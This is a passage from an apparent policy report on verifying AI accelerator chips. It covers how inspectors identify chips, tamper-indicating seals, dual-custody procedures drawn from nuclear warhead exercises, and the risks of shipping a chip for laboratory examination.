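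The operator has a legitimate reason to ask for time after a chip is drawn. The chip may be in the middle of a customer's job, and the operator has to move the work elsewhere, revoke the chip's keys and switch off the server. Somebody from the verifier's side should watch the server throughout, or the two sides should seal it as soon as the draw is over.

### What identifies a chip

The inspectors have to identify the chip twice. In the server room they match it to an entry on the list, and in the laboratory they confirm that it is the chip they removed. The laboratory match is easier because both sides can record any details they want when the chip is removed. The match to the list depends on older records, which are useful only if someone trustworthy made them before the operator had a chance to cheat, ideally at the factory or during installation.

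Ordinary buyers struggle with this too. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a set of presentations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do so alone. Those companies own the hardware and have its sellers' cooperation, advantages an inspector may lack.

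In Shavit's proposal, an inspector compares the chip's serial number, which is often burned into the chip and readable both electronically and by eye, with the number requested. Shavit treats a match as confirmation that this is the right chip, but a match is not enough if the operator has prepared for the visit. The table compares the serial number with other identifiers, and its judgements are inferences from how each one works.

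| Identifier | Who could copy it | Could an altered chip still present it? | Does it survive decapsulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Anyone with marking equipment, or anyone who can move a sticker | Yes | No |
| Electronic identifier | The factory, or whoever controls the firmware that reports it | Yes | The chip soon stops reporting it, but the stored number may remain visible in the silicon |
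| Device key | The factory, or anyone who extracts the key | Yes, if the key still works | Only while the chip still runs |
| Physically unclonable function | Nobody can easily copy the silicon, but someone with recorded responses could imitate it | Yes, if the change is elsewhere on the die | Only while the circuit still runs |
| Images of natural features | Very few people, though whoever holds the only set of images could replace them | Yes, if the alteration came before the images | Surface marks do not; some internal features do |

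None of these identifiers proves that a chip is sound. This is acceptable for custody, because inspectors want to take away any altered chip that still reports its own identity. The risk is that a sound chip could report the identity of an altered one.

A device key is much stronger proof of identity than a printed number because the chip uses it to sign a fresh challenge, so a signature recorded earlier is useless. But a factory that kept a copy of the key could load it into a second chip. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the difficulties when a verifier does not trust the designer or manufacturer. Even without a copy, the operator might still cheat by putting a sound chip in the slot and having the server forward the challenge to the altered chip in another room. The altered chip would sign the challenge and send the answer back. To rule this out, the inspectors would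 have to cut the server off from every other machine before sending the challenge.

A physically unclonable function is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. One kind uses memory cells that tend to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The factory does not choose the pattern, so it cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same one. But the inspectors can recognise the pattern only if someone measured it earlier, and whoever holds that measurement could program another chip to replay it. The reading also usually passes through the chip's own firmware, which the inspectors may be investigating.

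Images of natural features don't depend on the firmware. The lid of an accelerator has scratches and machining marks, and the board around it has small flaws in its solder and coating. Reproducing hundreds of these at microscopic scale would be very hard. Comparing two sets of images takes some judgement because handling adds marks. A new scratch is easy to explain, but the disappearance of a deep one suggests a different lid. Unlike electronic identifiers, the images can also help reveal whether someone opened the package after the inspectors photographed it, because doing so would probably disturb the marks.

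Each identifier has different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use several together. While the server is still in its rack and disconnected from the network, the chip can sign a challenge and report its electronic identifier. Once the operator has removed the cooler, both sides can read the printed markings and photograph the lid. A thief who presented a dead chip would fail the signature check. A hostile state with a copied key might pass that check, but its chip would still have to match any photographs taken when the original was installed.

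If no such photographs exist, an operator who transferred identities to sound chips before the inspection could still succeed. Inspectors could make this harder with a roll call, in which they have every chip on the list sign a challenge at about the same time and count the chips physically present. One chip could not easily sign for two, and the count would reveal any surplus chip. Copied keys would defeat the signatures but not the count, so the operator would have to hide the altered chips outside the declared rooms.

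### Tying a bare die to the chip that was removed

A chip's identity is hardest to prove in the laboratory, once the chip is a bare die with no markings and no working key. The die's circuits do not identify it either, because every die of that model has the same ones. If the operator claims that the die came from another chip, the laboratory needs evidence other than its own word.

It could prepare one by taking overlapping images, each of which includes features from the stage before and features that will still be there at the next stage. No published procedure for accelerators seems to require this, but the steps might be as follows:

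1. In the server room, both sides photograph the chip in its slot, with the server's serial number in the frame. After the cooler comes off, they take close-ups of the markings and scratches on the lid.
2. The laboratory photographs the lid again on arrival and takes an X-ray image of the closed package. The X-ray shows the outline of the package together with things inside it, such as the exact positions of the dies and small voids in the solder.
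3. The laboratory mills away half of the lid and photographs the result. The picture contains scratches from the remaining half of the lid and, next to them, the exposed part of the die. Along the die's edge are tiny chips left by the saw that cut it from the wafer.
4. The laboratory removes the rest of the lid and photographs all the dies while they are still attached to the base. This fixes which die was where before anyone separates and labels them.
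5. The laboratory detaches the suspect die and images its whole edge. During delayering it leaves one corner untouched, so that the images of every layer can include the same piece of edge.

A reviewer could then trace the die from the last layer back to its server slot. The corner links the layers to the detached die, the saw marks link that die to the half-open package, and the scratches link the package to the data centre. Anyone who substituted a die halfway through would have to reproduce the original's saw marks on the edge of the replacement.

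The chain breaks if any step removes all the old features at once. For example, if the laboratory leaves a package in acid overnight and finds a clean die in the morning, no photograph shows the die and the package together, so the record depends on the word of whoever watched the bath. Milling half the lid first is slower but avoids this. Where acid is unavoidable, the laboratory should treat one chip at a time and film the whole process.

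Some chips store their electronic identifier in fuses, small links that the factory breaks or leaves intact to record a number. If the fuses are visible under the microscope, the laboratory can read the number from the silicon and compare it with the number the chip reported in the data centre. A factory could have given two dies the same number, but a courier or laboratory technician would find it much harder to do this. The laboratory has to look for the fuses before it strips the layer that holds them.

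Both sides would need their own copies of the images, since a laboratory that held the only set could edit it. They could exchange hashes of the files as soon as the camera produced them, just as they exchanged hashes of their random numbers. Pictures of lids and die edges reveal little about the circuits, so a vendor has less reason to object to sharing them than the layer images.

It is uncertain how convincing such a match would be. The record fails if any of the three comparisons accepts the wrong item, so if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the record would have about a three-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The true error rates could be much higher, because the same saw can leave similar marks on neighbouring dies, and the same tool machines thousands of lids. To measure them, someone would have to take many chips from one production lot, mix up their dies, and count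 how often examiners paired a die with the wrong package. No such test appears to have been published for accelerators, and until one is, an operator could reasonably dispute the match.

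## Seals and tamper-indicating packaging

Photographs taken at the data centre and the laboratory can show that the same chip was in both places. They are weaker evidence that nobody altered it in between, because a skilled attacker might do so without disturbing the marks in the pictures. Nuclear inspectors have used seals to address this kind of problem since the 1960s. Seals are cheap, and a boxed accelerator is easier to seal than the hatch of a storage room. But people who have practised and can work in private have often defeated seals, and a state that controls a building can arrange both conditions.

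### What a seal does

A seal is a uniquely identifiable device meant to show whether someone has opened a container, not to prevent them from opening it. A lock can delay a burglar, but one who picks it and closes it again may leave no visible trace. *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also defines a tag as any natural or added feature that identifies an item, such as a serial number or the scratches on an accelerator's lid. Every seal needs its own tag, because otherwise someone could cut the seal off and fit another of the same model.

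A seal protects only the opening it closes. An intruder may avoid a sealed lid by going through the wall, so the container also has to show damage anywhere on its surface. Such a container is called a tamper-indicating enclosure, or tamper-indicating packaging when used for shipping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, treats the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal as one system. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors must examine all three before they can say that the system has worked.

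### The IAEA's seals

The IAEA's traditional seal is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. Its inner surfaces have random scratches and smears of solder, which identify the seal and would be hard to reproduce. The IAEA numbers each seal and records images of these marks before issuing it to an inspector. The inspector runs a wire around the item, threads it through the seal, and snaps the cap onto the base, which hides the marks inside. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, an inspector returns, perhaps years later, checks the wire and the container for damage, and cuts the wire. The inspector then takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the earlier images.

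The result therefore arrives well after the inspector has removed the seal. With a chip, the laboratory would have to wait for the result from Vienna or risk spending weeks destroying a chip whose seal turned out to be counterfeit. The IAEA wanted a faster check for its own reasons. In 2020, its *Safeguarding the Future* invited proposals for a seal that inspectors could authenticate on the spot without breaking it, and for materials that would make tampering more obvious.

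The IAEA ended up designing the replacement for its metal seal itself. The field-verifiable passive seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. It needs no battery, and no tools to attach. The inspector checks it with a handheld reader and reference photographs, and the IAEA says that the reader automatically records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. Inspectors used to record this by hand. For a chip, the automatic record might be nearly as useful as the seal, because a wrong number in a notebook can ruin a chain of custody just as theft can. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new seal is still gradually replacing the metal one.

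Fibre-optic seals have allowed checks in the field for much longer. The inspector closes a loop made of many plastic strands, and the seal body holds the strand ends in a random arrangement. When she shines a light into the loop, the ends form a pattern that she can photograph and compare with photographs taken later. One version also has reflective metal particles moulded into its body, which add a second pattern.

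Electronic seals monitor the fibre loop continuously. The model described in the 2011 handbook sends a pulse of light through the fibre about eight times a second and records when the loop is opened and for how long. If someone breaks into its housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its messages. A successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

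The IAEA sends small vials of nuclear material to laboratories in plastic capsules, which is the closest parallel to shipping a chip. Moulding gives each capsule a random swirl pattern, and the supplier provides reference images of it. Once an inspector presses the two halves together, the laboratory can get the vial out only by cutting the capsule open. The last column of the table is an inference about how well each type would suit an accelerator.

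| Seal | What identifies it | Where inspectors check it | Use on a chip shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder inside the cap | At headquarters, after removal | Possible, but the result comes late |
| Fibre-optic loop | Pattern of strand ends | In the field | Good, with a camera at each end |
| Electronic loop | Secret keys in the seal | In the field or remotely | Gives the time of any opening, but each side may distrust the electronics |
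| Field-verifiable passive seal | Etched patterns | In the field | Good, and has no electronics to distrust on the box itself |
| Sample capsule | Swirl pattern in the plastic | At the laboratory | Right idea, but made for vials |

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, more than 17,000 of which were passive (they had no power source). It verified 26,000 in 2023 and more than 24,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These figures show that a small inspectorate can verify seals routinely, but not that the seals reveal tampering, because a seal that someone defeated without being detected is also counted as verified.

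### How well seals resist attack

The best-known independent tests come from a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, led by Roger Johnston. An early paper, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, covered 94 seals. By 2006, when Johnston published *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the team had studied 244 in detail, from simple mechanical seals to expensive electronic ones, and had defeated all of them. An attack counted as a defeat only if the attacker removed the seal, then restored it or replaced it with a counterfeit, and the inspection procedure for that seal did not detect the change.

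The times are for one well-practised person with low-tech tools, using the fastest attack on each seal.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals took barely longer to defeat, with each extra dollar adding 0.3 seconds across the sample. Adding more seals of a similar kind might not help much either. At the median time, a practised attacker would need about seven minutes to defeat ten of them, which is very little for someone who has the box overnight.

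These figures are a little less reliable than they look, because the team tested only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind trials with people who use or inspect the seals. It tested another 7% in informal trials. For 22%, the team demonstrated the attack and users agreed that it would work, and for 30%, a briefing convinced them. The team relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34% because it had no users to ask. The table also omits practice time, which was often much longer than the time taken to devise the attack. Still, even if a large share of the untested attacks would have failed against an alert inspector, the seals would not look strong.

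Johnston reports that low-tech attacks could defeat some seals used in nuclear applications, but does not identify those seals. The field-verifiable seal came years after the study, so the study's results don't measure that seal's strength. According to the IAEA's handbook, an independent body assesses every authorised seal for weaknesses.

Johnston is more optimistic about procedures. About 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, most of which changed how people install and inspect the seal rather than the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the seal they use and to practise on attacked samples. Johnston does not report how many attacks trained inspectors caught, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

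Johnston also proposes a seal that stores a piece of information from the start and destroys it at the first sign of intrusion. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide that evidence. With Johnston's seal, the intruder would instead have to recreate information that no longer exists. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes. The IAEA's electronic seal uses much the same principle, erasing its keys when someone tampers with its housing.

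### The Sochi samples

Supposedly tamper-evident bottles failed at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where one party controlled the laboratory building. Each athlete's urine went into two numbered glass bottles. Their caps turned only one way, so in theory a laboratory could open a bottle only by destroying its cap. In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Sochi laboratory, told The New York Times that Russia's security service had found a way to open and reclose the bottles.

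The World Anti-Doping Agency appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and his two reports that year supported the account. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the laboratory's secure area. The bottles came back containing clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier.

McLaren's forensic experts later examined stored bottles under magnification and found scratches and marks inside some caps that normal closing does not leave. Some samples also contained more salt than a human body could produce, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

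More than two years after the Games, an insider told investigators that the bottles had been opened, so the experts knew where to look. This fits Johnston's view that inspectors have to know the attack they are looking for. The experts were also lucky that the caps had not been thrown away after testing and could still be examined under a microscope. Olympic officials keep samples for years so that they can retest them.

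Even then, the marks did not settle every case. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found the evidence insufficient against 28 of 39 Russian athletes who had appealed their punishments. The court had to decide what each athlete had done, a separate question from whether someone had run a scheme. In January 2018, a laboratory in Cologne reported that people might be able to open some of the newer, redesigned bottles by hand.

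An operator preparing for a chip inspection would have most of the Russian side's advantages. It controls the building, can probably buy the same seals to practise on, and can keep a sound accelerator ready as a substitute. A verifier with its own laboratory has similar advantages after the chip arrives, so inspectors should not rely on a seal in place of a guard when a chip stays overnight in either side's building. Dual custody arrangements cover how the two sides share the keys and the sealing. The photographs of the chip remain a useful second check, much as the urine was for McLaren's team.

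### Packing an accelerator

Nobody seems to have published a packaging standard for shipping accelerators under seal. The arrangement described here is inferred from how the electronics industry ships chips and the IAEA ships samples.

The accelerator should travel on its circuit board so the laboratory can examine both. Removing the package from the board in the data centre would require heating it, which could damage the evidence.

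The first danger is static electricity, which can destroy a transistor with a discharge too weak for a person to feel. Manufacturers therefore put chips in bags with a conductive layer, and anyone handling them wears a grounded wrist strap. Inspectors who usually seal drums of uranium may not think of this. Ordinary plastic and adhesive tape build up charge when rubbed or peeled, so tape and plastic seals belong on the outside of the case. An adhesive seal on the chip itself would also cover the scratches that identify it. The IAEA uses adhesive seals only for periods of up to about 24 hours.

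A laboratory is unlikely to mistake static damage for a hardware trojan, since a discharge can melt or puncture a circuit but cannot add a working one. Static could still kill the chip, which would then be unable to sign a challenge on arrival or go through electrical tests, and the operator could fairly complain that the inspectors had broken it.

Moisture can cause damage that is easily mistaken for tampering. The plastics in a chip's package absorb water from the air, and if the laboratory heats the package quickly to take it off the board, the water turns to steam and can crack the package or split its layers. Manufacturers ship sensitive parts in moisture-proof bags with a drying agent and a card that changes colour in damp air. If the card shows damp air, the laboratory can bake the part gently before heating it further. The card is also weak evidence about custody, because a bag that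 left dry and arrived damp has either leaked or been open. A box that has been in a cold aircraft hold should warm up before anyone opens it, so that water does not condense on the chip.

Shock can crack a die or the solder beneath it. A loose board would also rub against its box and get new scratches on the surfaces that both sides had photographed. A better case would hold the board only by its edges, with conductive foam around it to cushion a fall.

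A rigid metal case with few joints would leave an intruder few places to hide a repair. The IAEA already scans some storage containers with a laser that maps dents, pits and corrosion in three dimensions, then compares the map with an earlier one to check whether someone has cut and rewelded the metal. Inspectors used the laser on casks of spent nuclear fuel in Canada in 2024. A case for one accelerator is much smaller, so inspectors could scan all of it before departure and again on arrival. After the first scan, they would close the case with two seals of different types, so that an attacker who knew how to defeat one would still have to defeat the other.

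A small data logger inside the case could record movement, temperature, humidity and light. If the chip arrives with a cracked die and the log shows a violent jolt while the box was on an airport trolley, both sides have a plausible innocent explanation. Without the log, each could blame the other. A light reading is mainly useful for showing when the case was opened, which the parties can then compare with the record of who had it. The absence of a reading is much less informative, because sensors fail and batteries run out. The logger should store its data and transmit nothing, since either side may fear a tracker hidden in the shipment.

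### Intact seals and broken ones

The laboratory should check the packaging before it cuts anything, because it cannot restore the seals for a second inspection. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a similar problem for nuclear waste repositories, where inspectors cannot re-verify a container of spent fuel once someone has removed its seal and placed the container underground. For a chip, both sides would first photograph the case from every angle, scan its surface, read the seals and copy the log. They would then open the case and compare the chip with its earlier pictures.

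How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on the seals and on the opponent. Let t be the chance that someone tampered with the shipment, d the chance that the seals reveal tampering if it happened, and f the chance that an untouched shipment arrives with damage that looks like tampering. By Bayes' rule,

P(tampering, given intact seals) = t(1 − d) / [t(1 − d) + (1 − t)(1 − f)]

P(tampering, given damaged seals) = td / [td + (1 − t)f]

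Suppose that 1% of shipments are tampered with, that tampering damages the seals 90% of the time, and that accidents damage the seals on 2% of the other shipments. If the seals arrive intact, the chance that a shipment was tampered with falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If they arrive damaged, it rises to 31%, so even with good seals and few accidents, most damage would still be accidental.

Suppose the opponent is a state that has practised on the same seals, and d is only 10%. Finding the seals intact then lowers the estimated chance of tampering from 1% to 0.9%, which hardly justifies the effort of using them. Because d depends so heavily on the opponent, an intact seal is good evidence that a thief at a freight depot has not tampered with the chip, but poor evidence that an intelligence service with a night to work on it has not. It provides no evidence about what happened to the chip before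 the inspectors applied the seal or after the laboratory removed it.

Nobody knows the false-alarm rate f for accelerators, but the parties could measure it fairly cheaply by sending dead accelerators of the same model along the intended route in the intended packaging and counting how many arrive with cracked seals, dented cases or new scratches. Measuring the detection rate d is harder. Someone would have to tamper with some of the boxes and mix them with untouched ones before the inspectors saw them, roughly as the Los Alamos team did in its blind trials.

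Under the agreement, a broken seal should not automatically cancel the examination or count as a violation by the operator. If it cancelled the examination, an operator with an altered chip could avoid the examination by having someone damage the box. If it counted against the operator, a hostile verifier could damage the box to manufacture a violation. The parties should first check whether the broken seal is the original. Some of the IAEA's underwater sealing bolts make this simple because a reading device can still identify them after they break. If the seal is original, a clean crack suggests an accident when the log also records a jolt. A counterfeit seal is strong evidence that somebody opened the box, but not of who did it or whether they touched the chip.

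If the chip still matches its photographs, the laboratory could proceed and record the damage in its report. Both sides should also keep the seals, wires and case for as long as anyone might dispute the result, because the caps from Sochi became evidence only after two years in storage.

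## Dual custody: keeping either side from being alone with the chip

A seal is poor evidence that a box has stayed closed if a state has had a night alone with it. Dual custody is meant to prevent either side from having that time alone, by ensuring that neither can reach the item without the other's presence or consent. The simplest example is a case with two padlocks, with the operator holding the key to one and the verifier the key to the other. Each side must consent every time the case is opened. If an inspector lends the operator her key for the evening, she has consented, but the operator can open the case alone until she gets the key back.

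Sole custody with an observer is weaker, because the observer can object or report but cannot stop the side holding the chip from doing anything. A neutral third party, such as an international agency, could keep the chip out of both sides' reach, but both would have to trust a custodian who is alone with it. Organisations also make two of their own people watch each other, which guards against one dishonest or careless employee. Cankaya suggests something similar for inspection teams, with members from diverse backgrounds watching each other. This helps if somebody has bribed one inspector, but it gives the operator little protection if the verifier has ordered the whole team to cheat.

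Two padlocks also give each side a veto. An operator that expects a bad result can fail to turn up with its key, so dual custody needs deadlines and a rule that treats unexplained absence as a refusal.

### What happened when Britain and Norway tried it

The UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007 as a research project on how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify that another state had dismantled a warhead. The initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes its largest exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Torland was dismantling a fictional bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the plutonium. Luvania's inspectors had to follow the cobalt through several days of work to a monitored store.

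Torland presented the item only at agreed points, each time in a different sealed container. Between those points, the inspectors relied on controlling the rooms. They swept them for radiation before and after the work, checked people and equipment going in and out, and put seals on the inside of the building. At the end of each day, the item went into a secured storage area.

All equipment in the high-security area came from Torland, including the seals. Torland's staff were supposed to take every measurement and attach every seal while the inspectors watched. To prevent Torland from swapping the seals, the inspectors covered part of each one with glue and glitter shortly before use and photographed the random pattern. They later used their own software, outside the secure area, to compare photographs. Both teams signed the record of the inspection.

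Torland had too few staff to both escort the inspectors and help them, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors never sealed the vehicles to their satisfaction. Nobody authenticated the equipment that Torland supplied. Both teams were still highly confident at the end that they had met their obligations, although the Initiative acknowledged obvious weaknesses and identified several moments when Torland might have diverted material. None of the methods could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb, so the inspectors could only say that whatever Torland had presented had gone through the process.

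The organisers deliberately made the next exercise, in December 2010, less friendly. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), Britain now played Torland at one of its own weapons sites, with instructions to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help. Torland limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors. The inspectors spent much of that time changing into protective clothing because the two sides had never agreed whether "the facility" meant the room or the whole building.

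This exercise included a small trial of dual custody using seals. Torland presented a selection of seals of an agreed type, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away and tested it to destruction. The other set went into a clear plastic bag, which Torland's staff held while the inspectors watched. The Initiative called this dual custody, but it is closer to sole custody with an observer, since nothing physically stopped Torland's staff from opening the bag. Both sides lost sight of the seals at times before they were attached to the container, even though they knew exactly what to watch and had to watch it for only part of a day.

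The inspectors met their objectives but had little confidence in the results. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) later distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. People who get used to each other can mistake trust for confidence, which may partly explain the good mood in 2009, when the teams became friendlier over the week. It would make sense to rotate a chip's escorts before they know each other well enough to stop checking.

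The Initiative also concluded that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, takes a lot of time and work. Delegates from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States discussed the same problem at a 2011 workshop. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK* (2012) reports wide agreement that systems both sides could trust still needed major technological development.

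### Equipment that neither side trusts

The inspectors need cameras, seal readers and computers to maintain the chain of custody. If the verifier supplies a camera, the operator may fear that it also records the screens in the server room. If the operator supplies it, the verifier may fear that it quietly replaces pictures. Letting both sides inspect the camera doesn't settle the matter, because whoever inspects it last in private could alter it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe this problem for radiation detectors, where both sides want that last private inspection. They propose the following procedure:

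1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several copies to make sure that none would leak its secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.
4. The inspectors examine the second copy in their own facility, for as long as they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy on site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

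The host gets the last private look, but it doesn't know which copy the inspectors will use and which they will take apart. Suppose an operator supplies ten cameras and has rigged k of them. The verifier uses one and takes e others apart. The operator succeeds if the camera in use is rigged and all the examined ones are sound, which has probability

P = (k/10) × C(10 − k, e) / C(9, e)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the verifier examines one camera, the operator does best by rigging five, and succeeds 28% of the time. If the verifier examines five, rigging five cameras works only 0.4% of the time, and the operator does best by rigging just one. It then has a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance that the verifier finds the rigged camera. Examining still more cameras would raise the chance of catching the operator, but the 10% would stay the same even if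 the verifier examined all nine of the others, because the rigged camera might be the one in use. To lower it, the operator has to supply more cameras.

These figures assume that the verifier recognises any rigged camera it takes apart and that nobody alters either camera after the draw. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection, often treated as a panacea, exchanges one problem for another. The inspectors get enough time and access to examine a copy properly, but both copies need an unbroken chain of custody. The host has to guard the copies from the time it checks them until the inspection. The inspectors have to keep track of the copy in use from the draw until the inspection, and of the other copy until it reaches their facility. The seals that both sides lost sight of in 2010 had come from this kind of draw.

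In their 2012 paper, MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, and they set aside the case where one isn't. Inspectors who remove a chip because they suspect cheating can't make that assumption. The random draw still works against a hostile operator, but joint design probably doesn't, since a hostile designer could propose a component with a flaw that only it knows about. Every copy would then have the same flaw, so choosing one at random wouldn't help. Helguero and Hammon explore supplying the hardware and firmware separately in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*.

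Random selection is useful for cameras and seals because they are interchangeable. It cannot authenticate the suspect chip, because another chip of the same model may be sound even if the suspect chip is not.

The two sides also need to agree on who may reject a device. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which American monitors verified the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to a fictional country played by Britain. The monitors did not expect to have to justify their decisions about equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a botched check could lead to a false finding against them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and the monitors' refusals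 to answer made the hosts doubt their sincerity, even though the two countries were close allies. For chips, a simple rule might let either side reject a fixed number of devices without giving reasons and draw replacements from the sealed spares.

### From the server to the laboratory bench

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for dual custody of an accelerator, so this one is inferred from the warhead exercises. Each side sends at least two people, so one can stay with the chip while the other deals with paperwork or takes a break. The operator's technician removes the board, both because she knows the server and because the operator would otherwise blame the inspectors for any damage. An engineer from the verifier stands close enough to see her hands. The verifier only observes during these few minutes, so both sides photograph the chip before and after.

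Once the board is in its case, each side adds its own lock and its own seal. Each side presumably has plenty of its own seals and can replace one whenever it likes, so to open the case secretly it has to defeat only the other side's seal. The two sides can fix this by photographing both seals, or by adding glitter to each other's as the Luvanian inspectors did. A side that replaced its own seal would then also have to reproduce a pattern that the other side has on file.

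Each side keeps its own record. At every handover, both write down the time, place, seal numbers, condition of the case, and who gave it to whom. They then compare entries and sign both copies. If one record has the case leaving the server room at 14:10 and the other at 14:25, they write down the disagreement instead of settling on a time. A single shared record would hide such differences, and whoever kept it could rewrite it.

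The operator will want to review the verifier's notes and photographs for secrets before they leave the building. Torland did this, issuing numbered notepads and collecting them at the exit. To stop the operator from altering the record during the review, the two sides can first exchange a hash of each page and photograph. If the operator then withholds a photograph, the verifier can tell that it is missing and still check the others against their hashes.

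At night, the case goes into a room with two locks, one for each side. The building's owner could have tampered with the room beforehand, as happened at Sochi, where there was a hole in the laboratory wall. Both sides should therefore search the room, and each should install a camera. Guards would be safer but are expensive. Posting two guards from each side in eight-hour shifts would require 12 people a day, or 240 shifts over a 20-day examination.

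Staff shortages are likely even if both sides act in good faith. NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, lists limits on the numbers of monitors and escorts among the difficulties in its exercises with Britain. If the operator's escort falls ill, the case should stay locked until a named substitute arrives. The inspectors may be tempted to carry on without an escort, especially if they have only 75 minutes, but the operator could later say they had been alone with the chip. If no substitute arrives within an agreed time, the record should show who failed to appear.

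A fire alarm is harder to plan for because everyone has to leave. A packed accelerator, unlike a warhead, is small enough for one person from each side to carry out together. If the chip is lying open on a bench, people should leave it there. Afterwards, both sides go back in together, photograph the chip again and record how long it was unattended. Like a broken seal, such a gap should not automatically void the examination, or either side could escape a bad result by setting off an alarm. The length of the gap also matters because it limits what tampering was possible. Half a minute is enough to swap a case, which the photographs should reveal, but rebuilding circuits on a die takes much longer.

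One side can most easily act alone at the laboratory bench. After both sides remove their locks and seals, a technician has to handle the chip by herself. If she works for the verifier, dual custody becomes sole custody by the verifier, with the operator only observing, possibly for weeks. Much of the work happens inside a closed vacuum chamber, where the observer sees only what the screen shows. If the technician uses a focused ion beam, the observer may not be able to tell whether she is cutting the die or rebuilding it.

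The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing on the machine's settings in advance and by giving each side the raw images and machine logs as they are produced. At the end of each day, they return the pieces to the locked case. The observer still has to trust that the machine logs its own actions correctly, and electron microscopes cost far too much for anyone to supply ten and take five apart for inspection.

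### Whether it stops both kinds of cheating

The operator needs time alone with the chip to substitute another one, and the verifier needs time alone with it to plant evidence. Dual custody prevents both by never leaving either side alone with the chip. It works only from the moment both sides have the chip in front of them, so it can't stop an operator from swapping the chip the week before. Torland could likewise have presented a fake Odin bomb, and the inspectors would have followed it to the store.

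The argument also assumes that both sides are always present, which is hard to manage over several weeks. If an examination takes 20 days and the chip leaves the store every morning and returns every evening, it is moved 40 times. If each move has a 1% chance of a lapse in which one side loses sight of the chip, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Most lapses would be innocent. The parties therefore need to decide in advance how a lapse affects the finding, since afterwards each will favour the rule that suits it.

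The observer has to understand the work well enough to notice cheating. The inspectors in the 2009 exercise felt that they had rushed into the work and should have thought more about how the host might cheat. In a chip laboratory, the observer has to be an engineer who has used the same kind of machine on similar chips, because a diplomat could watch a technician for a month without noticing a false step. Few states have many such engineers, and a small state might have to borrow one from an ally or hire one from a company with its own interest in the result.

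Even perfect dual custody does not protect third parties if the two custodians collude. Suppose a dozen states rely on inspections that two large powers carry out on each other. If both powers would rather preserve the agreement than expose a violation, they can swap the chip together and sign matching records, which would make the false result more convincing. The two powers could also agree to blame the chip's manufacturer for an alteration that one of them had made.

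An outside body could make collusion between the two powers harder by adding its own lock and seal, because they would then have to recruit it as well. But it would also gain a veto over the examination, and it would need an engineer at the bench for weeks. The UK-Norway Initiative reports that delegates at the 2011 workshop discussed whether third parties such as non-governmental organisations should take part in warhead inspections, but reached no conclusion.

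## Shipping the chip across borders

Dual custody is designed for two parties, but at a border other people handle the chip. A customs officer can open the case or keep it in a warehouse, an airline loads it into a hold where no escort can sit, and either government can refuse to let the chip leave or enter. This can ruin the custody record even if everyone is honest. For example, an officer who has never heard of the agreement could cut both seals while searching for drugs.

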